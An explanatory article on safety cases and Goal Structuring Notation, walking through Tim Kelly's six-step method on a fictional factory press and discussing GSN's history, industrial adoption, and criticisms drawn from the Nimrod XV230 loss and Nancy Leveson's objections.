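# Tim Kelly's six-step method for building safety arguments in Goal Structuring Notation

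## Safety cases and Goal Structuring Notation

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. In Britain, new systems in defence, nuclear power and rail need one before entering service. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) shows such an argument as a diagram, so that a reader can see which evidence supports which claims. Researchers at the University of York devised it in the early 1990s. One of them, Tim Kelly, set out a six-step procedure for building the diagram from the top claim down to the evidence in his 1998 doctoral thesis.

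Safety cases, GSN and Kelly's six-step method are distinct but easy to confuse. A company can have a good safety case without any diagrams, and an engineer can draw a correct GSN diagram without following Kelly's steps. The distinction matters more now that researchers have proposed safety cases for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI models at least as capable as today's most advanced ones.

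### What a safety case has to do

In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, Kelly (2003) defined the purpose of a safety case as conveying "a clear, comprehensive and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe" in a stated operating context, and then explained five of the words in this definition.

*Argument* matters most, because the case exists to show how someone can reasonably get from the available evidence to the conclusion. The argument has to be *clear* because the reader is usually a third party, such as a regulator. The *system* can be a machine, a network of pipes, a software configuration or a set of operating procedures. The system only has to be *acceptably* safe, because nobody can achieve absolute safety, so the author has to compare it with some notion of tolerable risk. The argument also needs a *context*, because almost anything is dangerous if people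 use it in the wrong way. Kelly's example is a house brick, which nobody could argue is safe without saying what it is for. The author has to state which version of the system the argument covers, for how long, and what it leaves out (sabotage, for instance).

"Comprehensive" and "defensible" got no such gloss, though they are probably the harder words to hold an author to.

People also use "safety case" to mean the document that presents the argument, though some standards call that document the safety case report. Kelly mostly accepted this loose usage, but he pointed out that a firm can have a document titled "Safety Case" and still have no safety case if the document contains no compelling argument.

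### From codes to arguments

Under a prescriptive regime, the regulator writes the rules, such as a construction code, and the operator claims safety by meeting them. British regulators moved away from this approach after a series of accidents. Writers on safety cases most readily cite Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil and gas platform where explosions and fire killed 167 people in July 1988. In Kelly's reading of Piper Alpha and the Clapham rail crash of the same year, the companies involved knew about safety and safety standards existed, but the designers and operators had failed to demonstrate that they had thought about safety systematically and thoroughly. The standards that followed required operators to demonstrate this through an argument, in addition to passing inspection.

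Kelly (2011) gave further reasons in his lecture slides, *Introduction to Safety Cases*. Codes seldom record why a rule exists. Developers know more about their products than regulators do, so regulators are badly placed to write the right rules in advance. For software in particular, some older forms of assurance had come to look too indirect.

This account is brief and comes from an advocate. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases*, traced the use of safety cases to the nuclear industry of the 1950s, so Piper Alpha and other later accidents spread the idea rather than creating it. Prescriptive codes also remained in use. Kelly treated a prescriptive requirement as a safety argument that somebody else has already made, in which meeting the rule implies some degree of safety, and he expected a safety case to identify and address every applicable requirement.

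### Evidence without an argument

Engineers who were required to make a safety argument did not necessarily make a good one. Kelly had reviewed a number of industrial safety cases and commonly found that the argument was missing. The reports had plenty of evidence, often hundreds of pages of fault trees (diagrams that trace a system failure back to the component failures that could cause it) or failure modes and effects tables (which list the ways each component can fail and what follows). But they did not explain how this evidence related to the safety objectives, so the reader had to guess.

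Even when a safety case did spell out its argument, the prose could be hard to follow. Kelly reprinted a passage from a real safety case, with the system's identity hidden. In two sentences it refers to section 3.4 of one document and to hazard 17 in section 5.7 of another, then mentions that test operation will need operating limits while engineers gather data on the size of the problem. It is hard to tell from this whether the hazard is under control. Kelly thought text could be clear, and he printed a clear example beside the bad one. But not every safety engineer writes well, and a safety case needs cross-references because it brings other documents together.

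His group had been making similar complaints for years. *Safety Case Development*, a 1995 paper by Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, drew on experience in the aerospace, automotive, nuclear and rail industries. They reported that they always had to annotate an industrial safety case to extract its structure. They often found a convincing argument this way, but the reader had to do the work of finding it. They also noticed that a case tended to depend on a few key people who knew assumptions that were never written down. They did not claim that most safety cases were flawed, but thought it more likely that flaws would be introduced later, during maintenance, when nobody could see what a change would affect.

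All of this is testimony from people who were developing the remedy, not survey evidence, although Kelly says he checked his impression with practitioners, including some whose job is to accept safety cases.

### The elements and the links

The current definition of GSN is in *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British body for people who work in system safety. The notation has six core elements. The examples below come from a diagram of an imaginary control system in the first edition, Origin Consulting (York)'s *GSN Community Standard Version 1* (2011). "SIL" in the last row stands for safety integrity level, a grade from 1 to 4 for how rigorously a part must be developed.

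| Element | Shape | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim, written as a sentence that can be true or false | "Control System is acceptably safe to operate" |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | A short description of how a set of sub-goals supports the goal above them | "Argument over each identified hazard" |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence, written as a noun phrase | "Fault Tree Analysis" |
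| Context | Rectangle with rounded ends | Information that defines or limits the scope of a goal or strategy | "Operating Role and Context" |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement that the author takes as true without support | "All hazards have been identified" |
| Justification | Oval marked J | A reason for wording a goal, or choosing a strategy, in this way | "SIL apportionment is correct and complete" |

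Two kinds of arrow join the elements into a goal structure. *SupportedBy*, with a solid arrowhead, shows how the argument supports a claim. It can run from a goal to another goal, a strategy or a solution, and from a strategy to a goal. *InContextOf*, with a hollow arrowhead, runs from a goal or a strategy to a context, an assumption or a justification. Both arrows point away from the claim and towards whatever supports or qualifies it.

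No arrow may run from a strategy to a solution, so evidence always directly supports a stated claim. One goal may support several others, but no chain of arrows may lead from a goal back to itself. A small hollow diamond under a goal or strategy marks a line of argument that the author has not yet developed.

In the control-system example, the top goal is that the system is acceptably safe to operate, and context elements refer to the definition of the system and its operating role. One of the two goals beneath it is that the engineers have eliminated or sufficiently mitigated every identified hazard (a hazard is a potential source of harm). A strategy splits that goal hazard by hazard:

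- Hazard H1 is gone. The evidence is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification.
- The probability of hazard H2 is below one in a million per year. The evidence is a fault tree analysis.
- The probability of hazard H3 is below one in a thousand per year, on the same evidence.

A context element refers the reader to the tolerability targets, which explain why the limit is one in a million for one hazard and one in a thousand for another. In a near-identical diagram, Kelly also added a justification that one in a million per year is the limit for catastrophic hazards.

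By drawing the structure this way, the author asserts that the three sub-goals together are enough to establish the goal above them. They are enough only if the assumption holds and no fourth hazard was missed. If one was, the top claim can be false even though nothing in the diagram has changed. Under the Safety-Critical Systems Club's rules, an assumption or context attached to a strategy applies to the whole argument beneath it, so the author need not repeat it lower down. A justification applies only to the element it is attached to.

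The other half of the example concerns software. The primary protection system meets SIL 4, the strictest level, and the secondary system meets SIL 2, each with evidence about the development process. The only backing for that split is the justification in the table that the apportionment is "correct and complete", which looks more like another claim in need of support than a reason. Origin Consulting (York) used this weak spot to show how GSN makes an argument easier to challenge. A reviewer looking at the diagram could reasonably ask whether the two levels suit the hazards, and could send the author away to argue the point. Both editions of the standard state that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true.

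### Where the notation came from

GSN grew out of two University of York projects, ASAM (for "A Safety Argument Manager") and ASAM-II, whose industrial partners included Rolls-Royce, British Aerospace and Lloyd's Register. According to *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*, the university's case study of the research's effect on industry, the team first tried to apply the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work directly. Toulmin had analysed everyday arguments in 1958, separating a claim from the data behind it and from the warrant that justifies the step from data to claim. The industrial users found they also needed a way to present their reasoning at several levels of detail. The team took that from goal-based requirements engineering, in which engineers begin with what a system must achieve and break it down into smaller and smaller goals. The best-known method of this kind was KAOS, by Axel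 van Lamsweerde.

The second influence is plain in the early papers. In 1995, Wilson and colleagues still treated a goal as a requirement for the system to meet; it later became a claim that is true or false. Their version also had elements that today's core notation lacks, such as "choices" for recording rejected alternatives. It came with eight principles for building a safety case, a forerunner of Kelly's procedure.

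The notation lacked a settled definition. According to the University of York, early industrial users such as Rolls-Royce got promising but inconsistent results. Kelly, who had arrived as a research student in 1994, defined each symbol more clearly in his thesis and set out a step-by-step method for building arguments. He also dealt with two problems that come up once an argument exists.

Kelly and McDermid addressed reuse in *Safety Case Patterns*. They had noticed that engineers in the same field kept arguing safety in the same ways, and proposed writing those recurring arguments down as templates. Patterns seem to have been used less than they hoped. Habli and colleagues, themselves at York, found very little reported reuse, and attributed that mainly to how few people publish their experience. Kelly and McDermid addressed maintenance in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*.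 Changes in regulations or design, and new evidence, can undermine an argument that was sound when written, so they wanted engineers to assess how every such challenge affects the original argument.

Kelly's thesis is from 1998, but many authors cite it as 1999, probably because York also issued it as a departmental report, which the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Library* page lists as YCST 99/05. The second and third editions of the standard date it 1988, which must be a slip, since Kelly began his doctorate in 1994.

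Users from industry and universities wrote the Community Standard between 2007 and 2011, and the first version came out in November 2011. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 2* (2018) made clarifications and minor corrections. Version 3 (May 2021) changed more. It developed the notation for splitting a large argument into modules, and added ways to attach an argument about confidence to a particular link and to record challenges to a claim. Its rules for symbols and links are normative, meaning a diagram must follow them to count as GSN. A separate part presents Kelly's six steps as guidance.

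### How widely engineers use it

By 2003, Kelly's list of GSN applications included Eurofighter avionics, the Hawk aircraft, submarine propulsion, Rolls-Royce Trent engine controls and the Jubilee Line extension of the London Underground. The *Tornado Safety Case Report* (2004), for a military jet, explains the symbols in an annex before the diagrams begin, which suggests that readers could not yet be expected to know them. In an undated interview, Astah's *Visualizing Safety Cases*, Kelly added the driverless pods at Heathrow Terminal 5 and, "apparently", the vintage aircraft of the Battle of Britain Memorial Flight.

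According to the University of York, as of about September 2013, air traffic management, military aerospace and defence were the first fields to adopt GSN, from the mid-1990s. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic body, required GSN arguments in safety case reports. From about 2008 the notation spread to offshore oil and gas, medical devices, space systems and cars. It has remained established since then. ISO (2025), the international standards organisation, names GSN as a recognised notation in a specification on assurance cases for health software. The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance, *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, describes GSN alongside claim trees, a simpler related notation.

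There are few figures on how widely GSN is used, and the main ones come from one company, Adelard. This London safety consultancy sells ASCE, a program for drawing safety arguments, and also developed a rival notation, Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE). The University of York reports that ASCE had 3,000 licensed users worldwide, most of whom used it for GSN. It also reports Adelard's claim that 75% of all UK military aircraft had a GSN-based safety case.

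The second figure probably dates from 2013 or earlier, because York last checked the case study's online sources in September 2013. It is sometimes dated to 2014, the year of the national research assessment for which York wrote the case study. York repeats the figure without listing the aircraft or explaining how they were counted, so it could mean three quarters of aircraft types or three quarters of airframes. Adelard was well placed to know, since defence was its largest group of customers, but it also had a product to sell. The figure is good evidence that GSN was normal practice in British military aviation by 2013, but weak evidence for any exact share.

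## The six steps, worked through on a factory press

Kelly's procedure, as the Safety-Critical Systems Club reproduces it from his thesis, has these steps:

1. Identify the goals that need support.
2. Define the basis of each goal, meaning the information a reader needs in order to judge it.
3. Identify a strategy for supporting the goal.
4. Define the basis of the strategy in the same way.
5. Elaborate the strategy into new goals, and return to step 1 with each of them.
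6. If evidence can support a goal directly, identify that evidence as the solution.

Steps 5 and 6 are alternatives. The author applies the procedure recursively, first to the top goal and then to the goals at each level below it. A branch ends when the author reaches a claim that evidence can support directly. Some branches end sooner than others, and there is no correct number of levels.

The standard's worked example is a fictional automated press in a factory. Origin Consulting (York) printed the same steps and the same press in 2011, and little has changed since. Kelly had probably used a press as an example earlier. A February 1997 template by Kelly and McDermid lists an "Industrial Press Safety Argument" as a known use.

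### Stating the claim (steps 1 and 2)

The top goal (G1) is "Press is acceptably safe to operate within CCC Whatford Plant". To test a top goal, the author asks what the most fundamental objective is in this setting. The typical error is "jumping ahead", which means stating something that serves the objective instead of the objective itself. An author might start with "Interlocks fitted to machinery" (interlocks are devices that stop a machine from running while, for example, a guard is open). Even with perfect evidence for that claim, the argument would not show that interlocks reduce the risk enough. It is more important for the reader to understand that the risk has been reduced than to know how the engineers reduced it.

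In step 2 the author checks the goal for terms that the reader may not know or may understand differently. These terms can concern the system, its surroundings or the argument itself. The press goal gets three context elements, which refer to the design of the press (C1), its operation (C2) and the plant (C3). The goals further down inherit this context, so on later passes the author only has to check for new terms.

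The typical error here is to attach evidence as context. The Safety-Critical Systems Club gives the example of a goal that a system fails less than once in a million years, with the system's fault tree attached as context. The fault tree is the reason to believe the figure, so it belongs underneath the goal as a solution. Attaching it as context leaves the goal unsupported. For the press, a design drawing is proper context for the top goal because it shows which machine the claim is about. An inspection report is evidence, so it should not be attached as context.

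Every important phrase in the top goal gets a context element except "acceptably safe". The omission is deliberate, because the purpose of the whole goal structure is to argue what "safe" means for this system. If the author added a context element defining "acceptably safe" as "free of unmitigated hazards and compliant with the law", the first layer of the argument would move into a definition, where nobody would have to defend it.

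Even if the top goal leaves the phrase open, the argument still has to make the comparison with tolerable risk that Kelly had in mind. In the 1997 template, this happens one level down, where the author has to argue that no intolerable risks are present, that tolerable risks are as low as reasonably practicable, and that the remaining risks are negligible. A context element defines each of the terms "intolerable", "tolerable" and "negligible". The press example has nothing like this. Its lower goals claim that hazards are "sufficiently mitigated", but no element defines "sufficiently". Anyone copying the example for a real machine should add that definition.

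### Choosing a strategy (steps 3 and 4)

The author now asks what reasons there are for thinking the goal is true, and what statements would convince the reader of it. The answers should be claims that are easier to support than the goal.

One common approach is to divide the system, so that "the system is safe" becomes a claim about each of sub-systems A, B and C. The standard's diagram of this has only those three sub-goals, which is too few, because safe sub-systems can make an unsafe whole if they interact badly. In Kelly and McDermid's template for splitting a system by function, the author must also argue that the functions are independent or that their interactions cause no hazard. Another approach is to restate the goal in more concrete terms. A requirement for "defence in depth", for example, can become the claim that three independent protection systems will shut the plant down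 if they detect something abnormal.

The safety argument for the press uses two strategies. S1 is to argue by addressing all identified operating hazards, and S2 is to argue from compliance with all applicable safety standards and regulations. The diagram does not show whether either strategy would be enough alone.

The Safety-Critical Systems Club compares a strategy to a note between two lines of algebra. The first line might be 3xy³ + 2x²y² + 5xy = 17y, and the second 3xy² + 2x²y + 5x = 17. The note "divide both sides by y" explains how to get from one to the other, but it is not a line of the working. Similarly, an author should be able to delete every strategy from a goal structure without damaging the argument. If deleting a strategy removes part of the argument, the strategy contained a hidden claim, which is the typical error at this step. For example, an author might write "Argument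 over the operating hazards, all of which the guards control". The second half is a claim about the guards, and because it is inside a strategy, no goal or evidence has to support it. Starting with "Argument by" or "Argument by appeal to" helps keep such claims out.

The algebra also happens to illustrate step 4. Dividing by y is only valid if y is not zero, and the standard's example does not mention that. In step 4 the author looks for exactly this sort of thing. The author adds context for any undefined term, an assumption for anything the strategy depends on, and a justification if the reader might doubt the approach. (The 2011 edition described assumptions as "facts" about the system. The current one calls them assertions, which is a better warning.)

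For the press, "all identified operating hazards" needs a list of the hazards (C4), and "all applicable safety standards & regulations" needs a list of those (C5). The example has no assumptions or justifications at this point.

The engineers may have missed a hazard, such as the press throwing out a broken piece of metal, so a reader has good reason to question whether the hazard list is complete. The standard's examples treat completeness inconsistently. It is an assumption in the control-system example and does not appear in the press example. In an example of building arguments from the evidence upwards, "All relevant hazards are identified" is a goal. Making it a goal is the most demanding option and seems the best for a real machine, because the author then has to produce evidence of how the engineers searched for hazards.

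### Turning the strategy into goals (step 5)

Once the lists exist, this step is fairly mechanical. The author writes one goal for each item. The hazard strategy produces three goals, each claiming that the engineers have sufficiently mitigated one hazard:

- G2: the plunger traps the operator's hands.
- G3: the drive machinery traps the operator's hands.
- G4: the drive machinery traps the operator's upper body.

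The compliance strategy produces three more:

- G5: the press complies with the British regulations on providing and using work equipment.
- G6: it complies with the UK law that enacts the Machinery Directive, a European law on machine safety.
- G7: its programmable electronics comply with IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems.

The author can leave an obvious strategy off the diagram, but every split of a goal into sub-goals follows a strategy, and the author needs to know what it is.

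At this step, authors tend to make what the Safety-Critical Systems Club calls a leap of faith. Its example supports the top goal directly with the claim that a safety cage surrounds the motor, clutch and drive belts. The cage is relevant, but the reader cannot see why it would make the whole press acceptably safe. The remedy is to restore the missing steps, so that the argument goes from the top goal to the strategy of addressing each hazard, then to the goal about hands in the drive machinery, and then to the cage. Authors easily make such leaps because they know the system better than their readers do. A good test is whether someone who has never seen the press could explain how each goal supports the one above it.

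### Reaching the evidence (step 6)

Each of the six new goals now goes back to step 1. The standard follows only one of them, the hazard of hands in the drive machinery:

- G3: the engineers have sufficiently mitigated this hazard.
  - G8: a safety cage surrounds the motor, clutch and drive belts.
    - G10: the design of the press provides adequate protection features.
      - Sn11: inspection report.
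  - G9: the press will safely halt if someone tampers with the cage.
    - "More explanation required here..."

On this second pass the example adds no context and leaves the strategy implicit. The branch about the cage ends at the inspection report, but G9, the goal about tampering, has neither sub-goals nor evidence. The example deliberately leaves G9 undeveloped to show that neighbouring goals can need different amounts of work. Without support for G9, the diagram does not yet establish G3, because a cage gives little protection if an operator can open it while the belts are moving. The other five goals from step 5 are also undeveloped, so the top goal is far from established.

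Even the finished branch is a bit weak. The Safety-Critical Systems Club recommends stating unambiguously, in the goal directly above a solution, what that evidence shows, and citing the relevant section of a document rather than the whole document. "Design of press provides adequate protection features" is broader than the claim about the cage it is meant to support, and an inspection report could show many things. "Inspection found the motor, clutch and drive belts fully enclosed", with a section number, would fit the advice better.

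Kelly drew a more complete argument for a press's control system in his 2003 paper. One of its goals is that, after a point of no return in its cycle, the press can close unintentionally only if a component fails. Two solutions support this goal directly: fault tree results and results from tests aimed at the hazard. GSN allows several solutions under one goal, but the reader may then be unable to tell what each contributes. The standard's remedy is to add a layer of goals, one for each item of evidence. Here, one goal could state what the fault tree ruled out and another what the tests found.

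### When the evidence is missing

An author working downwards often splits a claim several times before finding that there is no evidence for the lowest goal or, more often, that the evidence covers only part of it. The author should first look for more evidence. If that fails, the author has to rewrite the lowest goal to match what the existing evidence supports, by making it less specific or limiting it more carefully, and then work back up the structure to check every goal that depended on the old wording.

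The standard does not apply this to the press, but the unfinished goal about tampering is a good candidate. Suppose the factory has a test record showing that the press stops when someone opens the cage's access door. Nobody has tested what happens when someone unbolts a side panel, and there is no time to do so before the safety case is due.

The author first weakens G9 from "halts if someone tampers with the cage" to "halts if someone opens the access door". G3 must change too, because a person who removes a panel may be able to reach the moving belts. It becomes a claim that the hazard is sufficiently mitigated while all the panels are in place. G4, about the operator's upper body, concerns the same machinery and probably relies on the same cage, so it needs the same condition. The change to G4 is easy to miss because one goal can support several others, and the author has to follow every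 arrow upwards, not only the one that led down to the problem. G2, about the plunger, can probably stay as it is. The top goal becomes "Press is acceptably safe to operate within CCC Whatford Plant while all cage panels are in place".

The claim is now weaker, and it creates more work. The description of how the factory operates the press has to include the condition. Readers will also ask how the factory makes sure the panels stay on, so the author needs a new goal, perhaps about a check before each shift, with its own evidence. If the regulator won't accept the condition, the factory has to run the missing test or fit sensors to the panels.

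Kelly argued that engineers cannot leave the safety case until the end of a project. If they find the gap early, they can add the panel test to the test plan, but if they find it the week before the press enters service, they may only have time to weaken the claim.

### Working upwards from the evidence

Sometimes the evidence comes first. Engineers may have run analyses and tests with no plan to write a safety case, or they may need to improve an old one. For these situations the Safety-Critical Systems Club adapts Kelly's six steps into seven that run from the bottom up:

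1. Identify the evidence and present it as solutions.
2. Infer the claims that each item supports directly.
3. Derive higher goals from those claims.
4. Describe the strategy that links each layer to the one above.
5. Add any context that the reader needs.
6. Check back down the structure for gaps.
7. Join the result to a known top goal or set of goals.

The standard's example begins with a fault tree analysis. The analysis's conclusions support the claim that a certain hazardous failure occurs at a rate of one in 100,000 per hour, and its introduction supports the claim that the analysts followed a company standard. Together, these claims support a higher goal, that the system meets its failure-rate requirement for that hazard. When checking back down from this goal, the author may notice that the argument also needs evidence that the analysts were competent, or that no common cause could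 make several parts fail together. The author then connects this argument to a top goal about the safety of the whole system. People rarely build a complete argument this way, because they usually know from the start what the top goal has to be.

The standard recommends this variant only for people with experience of GSN. An author working downwards can choose a strategy that determines the next goals, but one working upwards seldom can, because the evidence already exists. The author has to work out what the evidence supports and which combinations of claims might lead to the top goal, which takes skill and often several attempts. The author can also feel pressure to stretch an item of evidence to fit a claim it does not really address.

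With the press, the author would start from the inspection report and infer that a cage encloses the drive machinery. A beginner might go straight from there to "the press is acceptably safe", which is the same leap of faith in the opposite direction. A more experienced author would ask what the cage is for and identify the hazard of trapped hands. They would then have to notice that nothing in the file concerns the plunger, which the evidence would not help them do, because a hazard that nobody analysed leaves no evidence to start from. This may be the best reason for working from the top down, though the standard does not give it.

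## Objections to argument-based assurance, and the replies

Argument-based assurance means justifying confidence in a system by an explicit argument from evidence, and not only by compliance with set rules. The case for doing this Kelly's way depends on three premises:

1. Writing every claim down exposes the gaps in an argument.
2. Reviewers will look for those gaps and challenge them.
3. If the sub-goals are true, they are enough to establish the top goal.

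The best-known critic is Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who wrote *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, grouped her objections into three: people look for support for a conclusion they have already reached, write the argument after finishing the system, and treat the exercise as paperwork. Hawkins works at York, where GSN began, yet he largely accepts this as a description of current practice. He thinks engineers use safety cases badly more often than well.

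### Arguments written too late

Kelly warned against leaving the safety case until the end of development, because exposing a gap helps only if someone can still close it. Engineers who wait that long sometimes discover that no satisfactory argument is possible, and in extreme cases firms have had to discard finished products. If the product is kept, the safety engineers have to defend whatever design they receive. They may have to argue that a failure is improbable, when an earlier design change would have let them argue that it cannot happen. They may also no longer know the reasons for earlier safety decisions.

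Few firms publicise such failures, but Kelly found one at British Nuclear Fuels' Alpha Reduction Plant at Sellafield, a nuclear site in north-west England. The designers worked out a firm proposal more or less independently of the safety case, then passed it to the safety department. Its hazards were too serious for a convincing safety case. The designers' next proposal, produced in the same way, had other serious problems. Only the third redesign, in which they treated the safety case as part of the design requirements, was acceptable.

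At Sellafield, the late safety case exposed the gaps and the company paid to fix them, so the example shows that lateness is expensive, but not that it is dangerous. Lateness becomes dangerous when nobody will pay for the fixes. Kelly called the result the "apologetic safety case", which Haddon-Cave (2017) illustrated in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* with the line "X doesn't quite work as intended, but it's OK because...".

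Kelly's answer to lateness was to write the safety case in stages. He took three versions from a British defence standard for software:

- The team writes a *preliminary* safety case once it has defined and reviewed the system's requirements. It contains the main claims and the kinds of evidence the team expects to collect.
- The *interim* safety case follows the initial design and the first validation work.
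- The *operational* safety case comes just before the system enters service, with complete evidence.

Some regulators ask for more stages. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station, the operator had to present a safety case before first loading fuel, again before generating power, and again before exporting power to the national grid.

Kelly sketched a preliminary argument for a new car braking system. It has three lines of argument: that the engineers have addressed every hazard, that the brakes comply with the relevant laws and standards, and that they are safer than existing brakes. None of these has supporting evidence yet, but a customer or regulator can already object to the approach, and the team knows what its tests will have to show.

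Habli and two colleagues rejected the criticism that engineers only ever produce safety cases at the end of development, because this is not always true. But Hawkins, one of those colleagues, wrote in 2025 that some engineers still treat the safety case as a job for the end of the project.

Staging also cannot help a system that was already old when anyone first asked for a safety case. Haddon-Cave reported that, for such systems, Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid advised against trying to reconstruct the safety case the original designers should have written. They wanted engineers to look for hazards instead and identify where existing controls were inadequate.

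### Starting from "the system is safe"

Kelly's first step is to write down the conclusion. The author then looks for support, which invites confirmation bias, the tendency to seek favourable evidence and overlook the rest. The bias can spread to the reviewer. In *NYTimes* (2014), a thread on the System Safety Mailing List, the safety researcher Andrew Rae summarised Leveson's worry that regulators adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence, when they should act as adversaries. If she is right, the second premise fails.

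Both sides of this debate cite the loss of Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft. It caught fire over Helmand Province, Afghanistan, on 2 September 2006, after refuelling mid-air. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board.

BAE Systems, the Nimrod's manufacturer, had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before the accident. Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In passages quoted in the London Review of Books article *Normalisation of Deviance*, he wrote that the safety case had taken nearly four years, cost more than £400,000, and was "riddled with errors". The people involved had assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. No one at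 the Nimrod's home base had helped to write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed.

According to the review's summary, which Parallel Project Training reprinted in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, a catastrophic fire around the hot pipe, was both "Open" and "Unclassified".

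So the engineers had recorded the fatal hazard and noted that they had not dealt with it, which anyone who checked the entry could have seen. This looks more like a failure of the second premise than of the first, since the people who could have refused the safety case signed it off. They had some excuse, because the review found that BAE Systems had given them the misleading impression that the work was complete.

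Haddon-Cave called the result "paper safety", meaning that the documents had become a substitute for making the aircraft safer. The MIT Energy Initiative, in *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry*, used the accident to illustrate a "paperwork culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments for safety and do little to achieve it. It blamed the use of safety cases as such, which Haddon-Cave did not. He found, in a passage Hawkins quotes, that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have saved XV230, and in 2017 he still called safety cases invaluable. He wanted the armed forces to write shorter ones themselves, with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and to call them "risk cases".

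The Nimrod was not an isolated case. Haddon-Cave cited the earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where a former railway inspector testified that auditors tended to follow paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

Haddon-Cave also criticised GSN, though for its use in military safety cases generally and not in the Nimrod's. He complained of consultants who produced "outsized" GSN charts in back offices, sometimes without having seen the aircraft. He later recalled drawings that were yards long and barely stayed up on the wall. Everyone can miss a gap in a chart that size, even when the chart shows it explicitly.

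#### Replies from GSN's developers

Some practitioners reply that bias is not unique to safety cases. A contributor to the System Safety Mailing List called it a natural human failing that affects every form of regulation, and described a three-year rail project on which the safety case had helped the team keep track of hazards. The reply is fair, but a method that begins with the desired conclusion probably needs more protection against bias than most methods do.

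York researchers had identified problems with diagrams before the Nimrod Review appeared. In 2007, Habli and Kelly distinguished a safety case from a depiction of one, and warned that GSN can create an "illusion of truth". The next year, Kelly pointed out that nobody can judge an argument by counting its boxes or colours. One of his examples was a GSN goal stating that all identified hazards had been acceptably mitigated, with a reference to a hazard log where the situation was much less clear.

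A warning does not give reviewers a way to do better, but Kelly had also published a staged review process in 2007, which the Safety-Critical Systems Club reproduces in its GSN standard:

1. Understand the argument by finding its claims, strategies, assumptions and evidence.
2. Check its form, looking for circular reasoning, unsupported claims and stray evidence.
3. Check that the author has explained each step well enough for a reader to assess it.
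4. Criticise the argument. For example, does the evidence cover every hazard or only some, and does it concern the current version of the system?
5. Audit the evidence, to make sure that it exists and supports the claim above it.

A reviewer who finds serious problems at one step should usually stop there, since a poor explanation alone can make an argument look weak at step 4. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's example of step 5 is a claim that the engineers have closed every hazard in the hazard log. The reviewer should check that claim against the log itself, which would have been enough to expose the problem on the Nimrod.

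Omissions are harder to notice, and the reviewer needs to know the field to find them. A missing fact can damage an argument in two ways. A *rebuttal* is evidence that a claim is false, such as an old incident report of a failure that has supposedly never occurred. *Undercutting* weakens the step from evidence to conclusion without disputing the evidence. For example, if a car is travelling at 80 mph, the driver seems to be breaking the speed limit, but that no longer follows if the road is private.

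Since 2021, GSN has had symbols for this kind of disagreement. A dashed arrow runs from a challenge to its target, which can be any element of the diagram or a link between two elements. If the challenge succeeds, a cross goes over the target. The author can also challenge the challenge. But the symbols are an optional extension, and authors can use them only for objections they know about.

Hawkins tries to fix this by adding a search for objections to the six steps. The person building the argument goes through Kelly's steps once to produce one layer, then must look for ways that layer could be wrong before starting the next.

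His example is an insulin pump. The hazard log lists low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection, so the first layer of the argument has one goal for each. The author then looks for challenges and notes that the pump may differ from its design document, that users may modify it or ignore the guide, and that the hazard log may be incomplete. Earlier pumps had also caused allergic reactions to their materials, which is definite counter-evidence. The author can deal with a challenge by showing that it is mistaken, changing the system or the argument, arguing separately for confidence or for safe operation, or monitoring the pump in use. Tests showing that the pump is tamper-proof answer the worry about modification, while allergy is added to the hazard log and becomes a fourth goal.

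This is the most direct answer to Leveson because it changes what the author does as well as what the reviewer does. Its weakness is that the same person first argues both sides, although an independent review comes later. Hawkins also made up the example, so finding a missing hazard in it was to be expected. He left validation on more complex systems to future work.

### Whether the sub-goals are enough

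An author who draws sub-goals under a goal only asserts that they are enough to support it. Holloway noted in *Safety Case Notations* that safety arguments are rarely if ever deductive. In a deductive argument, true premises guarantee the conclusion, but a safety argument can only establish its conclusion to some level of confidence.

Even when the sub-goals really are sufficient, small doubts add up. Suppose a top goal needs six sub-goals, and a reviewer is 95% confident in each. If the six are independent, the reviewer should be only about 74% confident that all of them are true:

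0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74

If they are not independent, the answer depends on how the doubts overlap. In the worst case they never coincide, so each sub-goal removes its own 5%:

1 − (6 × 0.05) = 0.70

In the best case, the six sub-goals are either all true or all false, so a reviewer who is 95% confident in each can be 95% confident in all six together. If the sub-goals are independent, the reviewer would need to be about 99.1% confident in each to be 95% confident in all six.

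The 74% figure assumes that the hazard list is complete. If the reviewer is only 90% confident that it is, and that doubt is independent of the others, the figure falls to about 66%. Both figures measure how much support the argument gives the top goal. They are not the probability that the system is safe, since it may be safe even if a sub-goal is false.

Two items of evidence for the same claim support it less when the doubts about them overlap. Suppose each of two analyses has a 10% chance of missing a fault. If they are independent, the chance that both miss it is 1%, but if both start from the same flawed model of the system, it could be as high as 10%. Kelly's review process includes a check for such overlap.

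GSN has no place for numerical estimates of confidence. According to the software company BlackBerry QNX, this was a deliberate choice, because the inputs would be guesses. Rough estimates of "about 60%" and "about 75%" can produce an overall confidence of 78.73662772635%, which looks far more precise than it is. That is a good reason to leave the result out of a safety case, but not to avoid calculating it, since six sub-goals that each look solid can easily give a false impression of the whole argument. The company also noted that without numbers, engineers are less able to calculate how far the conclusion depends on each estimate.

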